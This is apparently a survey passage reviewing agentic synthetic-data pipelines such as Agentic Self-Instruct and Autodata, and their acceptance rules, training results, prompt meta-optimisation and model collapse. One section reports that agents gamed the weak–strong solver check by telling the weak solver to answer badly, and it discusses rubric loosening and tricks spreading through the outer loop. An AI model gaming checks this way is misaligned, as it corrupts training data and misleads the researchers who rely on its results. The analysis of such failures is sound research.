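| 4 | A draft model takes 5% as long per word as the large model, which accepts 70% of its words. A bigger draft model takes 20% as long, and the large model accepts 80%. With four words drafted at a time, should the team switch? | 45% | 78% | Accepted |

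The team in the last question should not switch to the bigger draft model. It gives about 3.4 words per check instead of 2.8, but each cycle takes 50% longer, so the speed-up falls from about 2.3 times to 1.9 times. A solver that considers only the acceptance rate will get this wrong.

The orchestrator's prompt instructs it to ask the challenger for "an ENTIRELY NEW question from a DIFFERENT angle", so the fourth question is not an edited version of the first. The orchestrator instead revises its request to the challenger each round, and the request grows longer as failures accumulate.

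Kulikov and colleagues saw a similar progression in real runs, usually from broad summary questions to questions about particular steps of an algorithm, details of experiments or numerical claims. They acknowledge that some questions and rubrics depended too much on specific numbers from the paper, which does little to teach general reasoning.

### Two versions of the acceptance rule

The paper's main text and the orchestrator's prompt, printed in the appendix, give different thresholds:

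| Condition | Main text | Printed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | Below 50% | At most 65% |
| Weak solver's best attempt | No limit | At most 75% |
| Weak solver scores zero on an attempt | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Strong solver's average | At least 65% | At least 60%, below 95% |
| Gap between the averages | At least 20 points | At least 20 points |

A question on which the solvers average 60% and 85% passes the prompt's rule but fails the main text's. The reverse is true for averages of 45% and 97%. The accepted questions had a mean weak score of 45.8%, which is compatible with both rules. The April page gives the same thresholds as the appendix, so the prompt may be older than the final experiment. The legal prompt also differs slightly from the reported results, since it stops after 15 rounds of improvement but the longest accepted run took 19. Anyone trying to repeat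 the work would need to know which rules applied.

### Computer science: questions that were too easy

The baseline was CoT-Self-Instruct, in which the model reasons and then writes each question in one pass. The weak solver averaged 0.677 on these questions and the strong solver 0.696, a gap of 0.019. On the accepted agentic questions, the weak solver averaged 0.458 and the strong solver 0.772, a gap of 0.314. The April page reports a similar change with an older version of Kimi, where the gap grew from 1.9 to 34 percentage points.

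Some increase was inevitable, because the loop rejected every question with a gap below 0.20. But the accepted questions were still hard when the weak solver tried them again. On 100 held-out questions of each kind, the untrained 4B model averaged 0.366 on the agentic questions and 0.630 on the one-shot ones.

The researchers then trained the 4B model on about 1,300 examples from each source:

| Training data | One-shot test, average | One-shot test, best of three | Agentic test, average | Agentic test, best of three |
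|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.758 | 0.366 | 0.484 |
| One-shot | 0.727 | 0.853 | 0.500 | 0.631 |
| Agentic | 0.774 | 0.894 | 0.632 | 0.768 |

The model trained on agentic data did better even on the kind of question the baseline was trained on. However, Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, supplied the rewards during training and graded both tests, so a model that had only learned what Kimi-K2.6 rewards would also score well.

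### Law: questions that were too hard

The legal experiment used court opinions and other public legal documents as sources, and it included an outside test and an additional grader. An extractor identifies the legal principles in a document, and the challenger then invents a new situation where they apply. For example, the extractor's instructions include the principle that an anonymous emergency call does not by itself justify a police stop. The challenger might use this principle to write a message from a shopkeeper whom the police searched after an anonymous call.

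One-shot questions had the opposite problem here: they were too hard. The weak solver averaged only 0.159, and on many questions at least four of its five attempts scored zero. Kulikov and colleagues note that most of these questions would have passed the computer science thresholds. That is true of the thresholds in the main text, but the printed prompt bans zeros, which would have excluded many of these questions.

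They therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that reads the pattern of scores and decides whether GRPO could learn from it. Three sets of five scores show what it looks for:

| Scores out of 100 | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All zero |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | −0.5 four times, +2.0 once |
| 10, 20, 25, 35, 50 | −1.3, −0.6, −0.2, +0.5, +1.6 |

The first set provides no training signal. The second rewards one good answer but marks the other four as equally bad, and only the third distinguishes among all five. When the judge rejects a question, it also suggests a change, such as asking the solver to apply a rule instead of reciting it.

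| Legal questions | One-shot | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's average | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver's average | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.558 | 0.415 |
| Typical spread of weak scores on one question (standard deviation, in points) | 7.93 | 12.63 |
| Average length in characters | 1,569 | 900 |

The gap shrank, and the weak solver's scores became more varied. The judge rated 52% of the agentic questions highly suitable for GRPO, compared with 4.8% of the one-shot questions. This is weak evidence because the same judge had chosen the agentic questions.

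The researchers trained the 4B model on 2,800 questions from each source and tested it on PRBench-Legal, a set of 500 legal questions, half of which form a hard subset:

| Model | All, graded by GPT-5 | Hard, graded by GPT-5 | All, graded by Kimi | Hard, graded by Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no further training | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| 397B, no further training | 0.404 | 0.277 | 0.358 | 0.226 |
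| 4B, one-shot data | 0.377 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.233 |
| 4B, agentic data | 0.441 | 0.315 | 0.393 | 0.266 |

With GPT-5 as the grader, the trained 4B model beat the untrained 397B model by 0.441 to 0.404. This doesn't show that the small model is better at legal work in general, since the large model had no comparable training in answering legal questions against a rubric. One-shot data alone gave the small model about 60% of its total gain, and on the hard subset graded by Kimi, it was enough to put the small model slightly ahead. The loop added the rest, raising the score from 0.377 to 0.441. Both GPT-5 and Kimi gave higher scores with the loop, so bias in Kimi's grading can't easily explain the improvement.

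A closer fit to the benchmark might explain the result. The printed prompts name PRBench, describe its questions and give both solvers' average scores on it, though they instruct the challenger not to aim for those scores. The orchestrator also had to send back any question longer than 1,000 characters. Kulikov and colleagues call the resemblance to PRBench's short questions incidental, but the length limit makes it largely predictable. The same limit could have been applied to the one-shot questions without using agents.

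### Scientific reasoning: small gains and unfinished answers

In the third experiment, the team generated mathematics and physics problems with definite answers. Problems from the Principia collection, which an earlier project had generated by prompting, served as both the challenger's examples and the baseline data. The orchestrator ran several challengers in parallel, picked the most promising problems and tested them. It accepted a problem only if the weak solver was right at most once in four attempts and the strong solver at least three times.

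The outside test, Principia Bench, contains 2,113 problems from existing benchmarks. The table shows percentages:

| Training data | Problems | Held-out generated problems | Principia Bench, average | Principia Bench, solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.43 | 59.54 |
| One-shot | 9,000 | 71.08 | 51.10 | 60.06 |
| Agentic | 9,000 | 71.86 | 51.47 | 59.91 |
| Both | 18,000 | 71.36 | 51.17 | 59.91 |

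On the outside test, agentic data raised the average by 1.04 points and one-shot data by 0.67. The 0.37-point difference is equivalent to about eight problems out of 2,113, and the model trained on one-shot data solved slightly more problems at least once in eight attempts. This result is weak evidence that the loop helps, since there is only one reported score per data source and no margins of error.

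Much of the improvement came from finishing within the limit of 65,536 tokens per response. The original model hit that limit on 17.1% of its attempts at Principia Bench, compared with 6.6% after training on one-shot data and 1.9% after training on agentic data. On held-out agentic problems, 945 attempts by the agentically trained model were correct where the original model's had been wrong. In 55% of these cases, the original model had run out of tokens and the trained model had not. In another 41%, neither had run out, so better reasoning or luck made the difference.

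Luck probably played a considerable part. Accuracy rose by 4.84 percentage points across 6,528 pairs of attempts, a net gain of about 316 correct answers. If 945 pairs went from wrong to right, roughly 630 must have gone from right to wrong.

The selected problems were also easier than the acceptance rule implies. The weak solver had failed at least three of four attempts on every one, yet the untrained 4B model got 52.4% right on the held-out agentic problems. A problem that the solver gets right half the time has a 31% chance of producing at most one success in four attempts, so many such problems will pass if they are tested repeatedly. The orchestrator's instructions count an empty answer as a failure if the connection is working. The loop may therefore have selected problems on which the weak solver ran out of time, and training on these would mainly teach it to be brief.

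### What "just right" means

Kulikov and colleagues conclude that questions should be "just right" for the model, which can mean making them harder or easier. The weak–strong gap grew in computer science and shrank in law, but in both fields training on the questions produced a better model than the baselines did.

Success by the strong solver is evidence that a task makes sense and that its reference answer or rubric is usable. GRPO also needs variation among the weak solver's attempts. A wide gap between the solvers guarantees that the strong solver succeeds, but not that the weak solver's attempts vary, as the one-shot legal questions showed. The science rule has the same weakness, because it accepts problems that the weak solver never solves.

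A gap between the large and small models can also reflect knowledge instead of reasoning. The solvers never see the source paper, so a question about one of its numerical results favours a large model that remembers the paper from pretraining. The legal judge's instructions warn against such questions, since the small model can't learn a missing fact through practice.

*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how rarely existing problems meet the requirement. The team collected about 78,000 mathematics problems from public training sets and had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, try each one eight times. Only 12.2% produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model solved most of the others every time, and never solved 6.3%. Difficulty also depended on the length limit. On a harder subset, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of problems that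 the model never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%. A problem that is suitably difficult under one limit can therefore be too easy under a higher one.

Agents often miss this target even when they can see how a model performed on existing tasks. In Luo, Wang and colleagues' *AutoDataBench* (2026), five agents saw existing computer tasks with records of six attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent had 45 minutes to write a new task that the model would solve between one and four times out of six. Only 14.6% to 25.0% of their tasks met that condition.

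DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also one of the five agents, so in that case it was writing tasks for itself. Its tasks fell within the target difficulty range most often, but it had the lowest overall score because seven of its 12 suitably difficult tasks had disqualifying defects. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its staying too close to the original tasks. A new task that is nearly a copy can easily match the original's difficulty.

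### What one usable example costs

The computer science experiment began with more than 10,000 papers. The loop accepted about 2,800 questions, and a final quality check kept 1,300 as training examples, roughly one for every eight papers. Each accepted question took an average of 6.59 rounds, all but the last of which failed.

The number of solver attempts can be estimated from the reasons for failure. In a sample of 880 failed rounds, 80% failed because the weak solver scored too high, 13% failed because the strong solver also struggled, and the other 7% have no stated cause. The estimate below assumes that these shares apply to all failed rounds, that each solver makes three attempts whenever the loop calls it, and that the strong solver never runs after the weak solver scores too high. The lower figures assume that the failures with no stated cause used no solver attempts, and the higher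 figures assume that they used all six.

| Per accepted question | Weak attempts | Strong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.59 failed rounds | 15.6–16.8 | 2.2–3.4 |
| One accepted round | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 18.6–19.8 | 5.2–6.4 |

That makes 24 to 26 attempts per accepted question, or 51 to 56 for each of the 1,300 examples that remained. These figures leave out the roughly 7,200 papers that never produced an accepted question. If those papers also averaged 6.59 rounds, all unsuccessful, the total rises to between 217,000 and 244,000 attempts, or about 170 to 190 per retained example.

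For comparison, 200 training steps with 16 questions each and eight rollouts per question (the number in the legal experiment) would need 25,600 attempts. Producing the data would then have taken around nine times as many attempts as training on it. Most of the attempts used to produce the data came from the 4B model, which takes little compute to run, but Kimi-K2.6 also had to write every question and score every attempt against about 13 criteria. The one-shot baseline needed no solver attempts to produce its data.

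More time may not make the process more efficient. When Luo and colleagues gave their strongest agent four times as long, its score improved substantially, but the cost of each usable task hardly changed.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a test that takes less compute. A small predictor, called a probe, uses the generator's internal activity to estimate in a single pass how useful a task would be for training. The researchers reward the generator based on this estimate instead of solver attempts. The generator can learn to write tasks that get high scores from the probe without being useful, so the method adds high-scoring tasks that fail with the solver to the probe's training data.

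### Revision or selection?

The legal comparison used the same challenger, source collection and number of examples for both datasets, and Kulikov and colleagues say that the loop was the only difference. But the loop both tells the challenger what went wrong and discards questions that give the wrong pattern of scores. The baseline questions were not filtered by score. The one-shot computer science questions passed the same quality check as the agentic ones but were not tested on solvers, and the one-shot legal questions were a random sample.

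The missing comparison is especially important in computer science, where the challenger writes a new question each time. A program could ask for seven unrelated questions about each paper and keep one that meets the thresholds. Four training sets of equal size would separate the possible causes:

| Training set | What the comparison with the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| One-shot questions chosen at random | – |
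| One-shot questions that pass the solver test | Selection by difficulty |
| Questions from repeated rounds, with no reasons for rejection | Seeing earlier questions and avoiding them |
| The full loop | Explaining what was wrong |

The last three would need the same budget of solver attempts and calls to Kimi. In law, all four would need the same length limit, and several training runs per set would show how much the results vary by chance.

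The legal data contains one sign that feedback helped. If every round had the same chance of success, more accepted questions would come from the first round than from any later one. Only about 2% came from the first round, and the median accepted question took four rounds, so rounds two to four must have averaged at least 16% each. The questions probably improved after the first round, but the judge could also have become more lenient, since it saw its earlier verdicts and was instructed to ask for improvement when unsure.

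In both datasets, larger models supplied the tasks and the rewards. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the 4B model could have improved by running the loop on itself.

### Related tests and replications

The nearest independent test comes from *CalibForge* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which generates tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. An author agent researches a problem, builds the task with its tests and solves it once. In the version most like Autodata, a stronger and a weaker DeepSeek model then each attempt the task once. The author agent can stop when the stronger model passes and the weaker one fails. Otherwise it revises the task and tries again, for up to 50 rounds.

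At first only 19% of tasks gave this result, but the system eventually kept 96%. Repeated attempts could explain this increase even if revision didn't improve the tasks. With a fresh 19% chance in each round, 96% of tasks would succeed within 15 rounds.

The training results are more informative. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on a teacher's successful attempts at each kind of task and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

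| How the author agent built the tasks | Score after training |
|---|---|
| No solver feedback | 17.60% |
| Feedback from a single solver | 23.97% |
| Three different solvers, at least one passing and one failing | 29.21% |
| Stronger solver passing, weaker solver failing | 30.71% |

Tasks built with solver feedback were clearly better, and comparing solvers was better than using one. But the two best versions combined revision with selection. Training on only the tasks that passed on the first attempt would have shown the effect of selection alone.

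*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Meta group, describes AutoInteract, which revises in a stricter sense. It turns a coding task into a conversation in which a simulated user reveals the requirements bit by bit. The task and its tests stay fixed, so the agent can change only what the user reveals and when. A conversation passes if the weak solver scores at most 40% and the strong solver at least 70%.

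In one example, the first version pointed to the likely code change, and the weak solver scored 67%. The second version removed the clue but also removed an example file that solvers needed, and the strong solver scored only 67%. The third version restored the file and added follow-up requirements. The weak solver then scored 25% and the strong solver 100%, and the conversation passed.

Over five rounds of revision, the share of accepted conversations rose from 9.4% to 28.1% for algorithm problems and from 26.6% to 50.9% for software repairs. Again, fresh attempts would in theory have reached higher shares, 45% and 84%, if each had the original chance of success. But real chances vary between tasks, and some coding tasks may be too easy or too hard however the user presents them, so these figures don't show whether feedback works better than trying again.

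AutoInteract also shows the value of checking answers with tests rather than a language model judge. With the tests, training raised a 4B model's average across three benchmarks from 21.0 to 34.0. When a language model judged the solvers' answers during data generation instead, the average reached 25.0. Agentic Self-Instruct had no tests to run for its computer science and legal questions.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues had an agent build benchmarks and tested them on a model that had not been used to develop them. One benchmark was hard for all three models involved. The two used to develop it scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100, and the outside model scored 39.1. The same test would be useful for Agentic Self-Instruct's questions, because both of its solvers are Qwen models and the gap between their scores might be specific to that family.

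The mathematics experiments in *MagicBeanStalk* suggest that selecting problems can improve training substantially, though it has limits. Training gpt-oss-120b on all 78,000 problems raised its average score by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. Questions selected for difficulty would therefore probably have been a stronger baseline for Autodata than random one-shot questions.

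Lu and colleagues did better still, with a gain of 8.6 points, by breaking hard problems into simpler parts, writing new variants of the parts and combining these into new problems. In a separate test, they compared this method with asking a strong model for variations on the same starting problems, which the model being trained solved only sometimes or never. Both sets of new problems had to pass the same difficulty filter. Models trained on equal numbers of them scored 69.2 with the decomposition method and 63.9 with the variations, so how the generator constructed the problems mattered even after selection. The method works by decomposition, though, so feedback may not account for most of the benefit.

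Selection also can't add examples that a collection lacks. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes agents that assemble data for supervised fine-tuning. The model's best score on IFEval was 78.15 when the agents could only select and edit examples, and 81.58 when they could also generate examples for skills that the model lacked. Its score on one skill, repeating the user's prompt, had stayed near 40% for eight rounds and rose to 75.6% as soon as the agents added a generated batch.

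Others have begun to rebuild Agentic Self-Instruct. DuckCa's *Autodata* is a small open-source version, and *autosynth* is a Python package that lets users adapt the loop to their own subject. Both make it easier to generate data this way, but a replication would also have to train models on that data and compare them with a baseline with the same budget.

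## 2026: Agents that learn from failures and rewrite their own instructions

Agentic Self-Instruct starts each source paper with the same instructions and keeps nothing it discovered about earlier papers. Other systems carry lessons forward, and some use a model's past failures to decide which tasks to generate next. In another Autodata experiment, agents also rewrote the generator's instructions.

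### Choosing data from a student's errors

*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) was an early testbed for this idea. A teacher agent generates training data for a student model, receives feedback on the student's performance, and decides what to generate next. If a student correctly answers 85% of percentage questions, 40% of ratio questions and no geometry questions, whether the teacher should focus on ratios or geometry depends partly on how the student is trained. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions can teach a skill the student has never shown, but GRPO has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails.

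Khan and colleagues built three environments that give the teacher different amounts of structure. They covered mathematics, programming, tool use and questions about images, and their example teachers improved the students in all three environments. They also studied the effect of the skill discovery module, which identifies the skills the tasks require. A poor module could mislead a good teacher. For example, if it labels the ratio mistakes "long word problems", the teacher will write longer questions instead of ones that address the trouble with ratios.

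Feedback from a trained student takes a lot of time and compute, because each new decision needs another training run, but it measures what the developer wants to know, which is whether training on the data helps. Autodata's loop tests a question before any model trains on it. This takes much less compute, but it only predicts whether training will help.

### AutoSynthData: failures as raw material

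In October 2026, the business software company ServiceNow introduced *AutoSynthData* (Esakkiraja, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2026), a method for training agents that work inside company systems. According to SnipVote's AI-written summary, *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), the method uses records of the target agent's failures and a stronger teacher's successful attempts to create new tasks for the same environment, each with a verifier. The developer trains the agent on these tasks, then repeats the process with its remaining failures.

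For example, the agent might have to close a former employee's account and pass any open support tickets to a colleague. The agent closes the account first and then can't reassign the tickets. The teacher reassigns them first and succeeds. In a new task, the agent might have to retire a shared mailbox that still contains unanswered requests. The verifier would check that every request has a new owner and that the mailbox is closed.

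The two records give roughly the same information as Autodata's weak and strong solvers. The failure suggests that the agent has something to learn, and the teacher's success proves that the original task is possible. Neither proves anything about the new task, so it needs its own check. The new task's difficulty can also differ from the original's. In *AutoDataBench*, agents could read records of six attempts at existing tasks, yet at most a quarter of their new tasks had the intended difficulty.

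SnipVote says the benefit is practical, because teams would no longer have to turn failed tests into training tasks by hand. That would save labour even if the generated tasks were no better than handmade ones, but it is not evidence that training on them produces better agents.

### When the task is at fault

An agent may fail because the instruction is flawed rather than because it lacks a skill. One instruction in Self-Challenging Agents asked the solver to return a thermostat but didn't identify the customer, so no solver could have succeeded, and training on variations of that failure would have been pointless.

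*WorkFactory* (Dai, 2026) describes a system that uses failures to repair the tasks themselves. The system starts with something a professional might want done, then plans what information the work requires, where each piece will be found and which pieces depend on others. For a task to report a foreign subsidiary's costs in euros, the plan would include an exchange rate and the file that contains it. A model then attempts the finished task in a trial run, and if it fails because information is missing or contradictory, the system repairs the task without changing the intended work.

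The system produced 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations. A teacher model carried them out, and three Qwen models trained on the records of its work. All three improved on four tests of professional work. The 35-billion-parameter model rose from 879 to 1,565 on GDPval-AA, which uses the Elo rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would be expected to win about 98% of comparisons with the original.

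Most of that improvement could be distillation from the teacher. The evidence for the repairs comes from separate experiments on the system's components, in which planning and repair led to fewer defects in trial runs and better trained models. Dai also found that adding more tasks brought diminishing returns, though how much they diminished depended on the model.

### Agents in charge of the whole dataset

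A developer can also give an agent a target and let it decide how to build the data. In *Exploring Autonomous Agentic Data Engineering for Model Specialization*, Luo, Ru and colleagues (2026) had agents plan, generate and revise training data for several specialised fields. The agents used the student model's improvement after training to guide their work. Training on data from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved one student by 57.29%.

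If that is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, a student that scored 30 points would rise to about 47. The figure measures the combined effect of GPT-5.2's knowledge and its decisions about the data. Isolating the effect of the decisions would require comparing this data with an equal amount that GPT-5.2 wrote in a single pass. Luo, Ru and colleagues do show that an agent can run the process from start to finish without a human-designed workflow.

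*DataMaster* (Du and colleagues, 2026) organises such work as a branching search. Some steps bring in outside data, while others clean or adapt the data already collected. Each branch keeps a usable version of the dataset, so the agent can return to an earlier version if a change turns out badly. A shared memory carries findings from one branch to another. To find out whether a change helped, the agent still has to train a model.

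### Autodata's outer loop

Kulikov and colleagues also experimented with improving the data agent itself, which they call meta-optimisation. They used a signal that takes less compute to measure, the pass rate, which is the share of generated questions that meet the acceptance rule. An inner loop writes and tests questions about computer science papers, and an outer loop rewrites the inner loop's prompts to raise the pass rate. Neither loop changes any model's weights.

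The outer loop keeps a collection of prompt versions, each stored as a set of edits to the original. One iteration has seven steps:

1. **Select.** The program picks an existing version, called the parent, and favours those with high pass rates.
2. **Run.** The inner loop uses the parent's prompts on a small batch of training papers and saves the solvers' answers and scores.
3. **Diagnose.** An agent reads these records and writes an analysis of the recurring failures.
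4. **Edit.** A coding agent reads the analysis and the history of earlier attempts, then changes the prompts.
5. **Retest.** The program runs both the parent and the new version on a separate set of validation papers.
6. **Accept or reject.** The new version joins the collection only if its score is strictly higher than its parent's.
7. **Record.** The result goes into a history log for later iterations.

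In the first step, the probability of choosing version c depends on its score s_c:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1$$

If three versions have pass rates of 62%, 70% and 80%, the program picks them about 11%, 24% and 65% of the time. It sometimes picks the weaker versions because editing one of them might lead to a better version.

Kimi-K2.6 diagnosed the failures, edited the prompts and ran the inner loop. The researchers used 50 training papers and 25 validation papers. Over 233 iterations, the program accepted 126 edits, and the pass rate rose from 62.1% to 79.6%.

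The acceptance step was noisy because the solvers' answers vary from run to run. An edit that made no difference would beat its parent almost half the time, and the program accepted 54% of all edits, so many may have been accepted by chance. The researchers reduced this problem by retesting a version whenever the program chose it as a parent, and they reported averages. But the final score apparently came from the same validation papers used to select the edits, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new papers.

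### What the optimiser changed

The outer loop made four main changes to the prompts:

- Questions must test knowledge specific to the paper.
- The background text must not give away the paper's solution.
- Rubrics may only award points, never deduct them, and no criterion may be worth more than seven.
- Rubrics must follow a strict data format.

The format rule fixed an error that made the evaluation fail when rubrics gave weights as text, such as "+8", instead of the number 8, as some had. The fix raises the pass rate and stops the system from discarding good questions, but it doesn't improve the questions themselves.

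The ban on deductions is a more complicated tradeoff because it prevents false penalties but also removes deserved ones. Suppose a good answer earns 16 of a rubric's 20 points, or 80%. If the judge wrongly deducts eight points for an error, the score drops to 40%, and the question fails because the strong solver appears to have struggled. According to Kulikov and colleagues, judges often misapplied deductions in this way. Without deductions, however, GRPO training could reward a long answer that mentions every likely point and gets several others wrong.

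The first change may conflict with the purpose of the data. Under the new prompt, the challenger must treat a question as too easy if solvers can answer it correctly without having read the paper. But the solvers never see the paper, so a challenger that followed this rule literally would have to write questions that favour whichever model remembers the paper from pretraining.

### Two reports of the same experiment

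The Autodata page from April 2026 gives much lower pass rates than the July paper:

| | April page | July paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the original prompts | 12.8% | 62.1% |
| Pass rate after optimisation | 42.4% | 79.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Training and validation papers | 50 and 25 | 50 and 25 |
| Edits accepted | 126 of 233 | 126 of 233 |
| Validation samples | Not stated | 100 |
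| Time limit per session | Not stated | 6 hours |

The identical counts suggest that both accounts describe a single optimisation run whose results the team measured in two ways. Neither explains the difference. The six-hour limit could explain it, because a longer session gives the inner loop more chances to find an acceptable question. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about seven times as many attempts would raise the pass rate from 12.8% to 62.1% with no change to the prompts.

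If that is what happened, extra time improved the original prompts' result by 49 points, more than optimisation did under either measurement. The optimised prompts would still be useful because they reach acceptable questions sooner. But the time limit would largely determine how large the optimiser's benefit appears, which Kulikov and colleagues reported as a tripling in April and an increase of just over a quarter in July.

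### Does a higher pass rate train a better model?

The experiment did not test whether questions from the optimised prompts train better models. The abstract's "even larger performance uplift" from meta-optimisation refers to the pass rate. The team compared models trained on inner-loop data with models trained on one-shot questions, but reported no model trained on questions from the optimised prompts. A direct test would train one copy of the same 4B model on questions from the original prompts and another on an equal number from the optimised prompts, then compare the two on an outside benchmark.

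Raising the pass rate from 62.1% to 79.6% reduces the attempts needed per accepted question from about 1.61 to 1.26. If each attempt takes the same compute, this saves 22% of the compute per accepted question, even if the questions are no more useful.

Evidence from a related problem suggests caution about assuming more. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents develop methods for selecting training data, designing rewards and ordering examples, but not for writing new tasks. After each training run, the agents received scores from one test, called the in-loop test. The researchers hid other benchmarks from the agents and used them only to evaluate the final choice.

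Results on the in-loop problems and the hidden benchmarks often agreed. When agents selected mathematics examples for supervised fine-tuning, the trained model solved 56.7% of the in-loop problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 43.3% after training on a random selection. Its average on four hidden benchmarks also rose from 59.7% to 65.6%. The largest gain, 13.3 points on the AIME 2025 competition problems, probably amounts to only four more problems out of 30.

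Reward design gave a less reassuring result. The table shows average accuracy per attempt:

| Reward used in training | In-loop test | MATH-500, hidden from the agents |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers only | 34.1% | 30.1% |
| Designed by agents, one plan at a time | 36.3% | 30.8% |
| Designed by agents, three plans in parallel | 36.7% | 27.9% |

The reward with the best in-loop score did worse on MATH-500 than simply rewarding correct answers. Ding and colleagues also report that later improvements on the in-loop test did not always carry over to hidden tests. Their in-loop score came from a model trained with the chosen strategy. Autodata's pass rate describes questions that no model has yet trained on, so it is less direct evidence of how training will turn out and needs at least as much checking.

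### Meeting the rule without doing the work

Both of Autodata's loops depend on a gap between the weak and strong solvers, and an agent can create that gap without improving a question. Kulikov and colleagues found that some agents changed the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak.

Suppose a question is too easy, with the weak solver averaging 72% and the strong one 76%. If an added instruction makes the weak solver answer badly and lowers its average to 40%, the gap grows from 4 points to 36, and the question enters the dataset even though the loop was supposed to reject questions like it. During training, the same model receives the question without the added instruction and does well again.

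The team partly addressed this by restricting what the agents could do, and would like stronger safeguards so that it can give them more freedom again. Several rules in the printed prompts serve this purpose. In the science experiment, for instance, the orchestrator must test every question through a fixed evaluation program and may not start its own solvers or simulate their answers. A fixed program is stronger protection than an instruction not to cheat, but it doesn't prevent every form of cheating. In the computer science set-up, the orchestrator writes the file that the program reads, so it could in principle put a harmful instruction in the question's background text.

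One-shot legal questions were too hard, so the loop needed to raise the weak solver's scores. A challenger could take a different shortcut here by making the rubric more lenient, for example by replacing "correctly states the rule" with "addresses the rule". The challenger's instructions forbid this, and the judge's instructions call it "gaming, not improvement". The judge must compare each revised rubric with the previous one and check for fewer criteria, lower weights or vaguer wording.

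Questions that depend on incidental numbers are a subtler failure, because the agent may produce them even when it follows every instruction. If a paper reports that a method reached 83.7% accuracy with 12 layers, a rubric can award most of its points for those figures, so a solver that correctly explains why extra layers help would score badly. Kulikov and colleagues found such questions and rubrics in their computer science data, and the optimiser's requirement that questions be specific to the paper could easily produce more.

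The outer loop could also spread a trick, because it keeps any edit that raises the pass rate, whatever the reason, and later versions inherit that edit. Agents in later iterations also read the shared history log, so they could learn about a trick that had worked and use it in a different version of the prompts.

### How much to automate

The argument for full automation starts with the work that human design requires. AgentInstruct needed people to build a workflow for each skill, and those workflows stayed fixed even as the student model changed. An agent can adjust the data after every round of training and work on many fields at once. It may also try things that people would overlook. Kulikov and colleagues call removing deductions from rubrics counter-intuitive, since penalising errors had seemed helpful in theory. They outline a fully self-improving system that would update both the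 data agent's instructions and its weights while the solver trains.

The same team doubts that developers should remove people completely. Two of its members, Weston and Foerster, had argued in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) for co-improvement, in which people stay involved by giving feedback and doing research with the AI system. Kulikov and colleagues think this is a better path for data creation in particular, because training data shapes both what a model can do and whether it behaves safely.

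Autodata gives some support to that position. Its acceptance rule could not distinguish a hard question from a sabotaged solver, or good reasoning from a remembered number, and the researchers had to look beyond the scores to find these faults. In Self-Guided Self-Play, researchers likewise read generated theorems and rewrote the judge's instructions as new flaws appeared. Another agent might do this reading, although Autodata's quality verifier was already such an agent and still let through questions tied to incidental numbers.

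Reviewing a small dataset need not take much human work. At two minutes per question, one person could read all 1,300 of Autodata's computer science training questions in about 43 hours. At that rate, the 22 million pairs from AgentInstruct would take more than 350 working years, so people can only read samples and decide which tests the data must pass.

Ding and colleagues divide the work by having agents choose which ideas to pursue, while a fixed program runs the experiments and keeps the hidden results out of the agents' memory. A human researcher reviews the final strategy and those results, then decides whether to adopt it. A hidden test would probably expose data made with a sabotaged solver, because a model gains little from questions it could already answer. It would not reveal an unsafe habit it doesn't measure, so someone still has to decide what else to look for.

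## Since 2023: What generated data passes on to the models trained on it

Some faults in generated data don't show in any single example. Rare kinds of task can disappear from a dataset even when every remaining task is sound, and a model can pick up a generator's preferences from data that never mentions them. Researchers have studied both effects since 2023, mostly with simple generators rather than agents.

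### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes how models degrade when each generation trains on the previous generation's output. The models first lose the rare cases in the original data. Eventually their output covers only a narrow range and bears little resemblance to the original data.

The same thing happens to a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance (a measure of spread), and use these to define a new curve. Then draw the next 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the sample's variance is on average a little too low. With n numbers per round,

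$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{k+1}] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_k$$

With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰). The mean also drifts, so the curve ends up in the wrong place as well as too narrow.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when estimating variance. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still tends to zero. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant while the variance in most runs shrinks. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so collapse is slow when each round has a lot of data.

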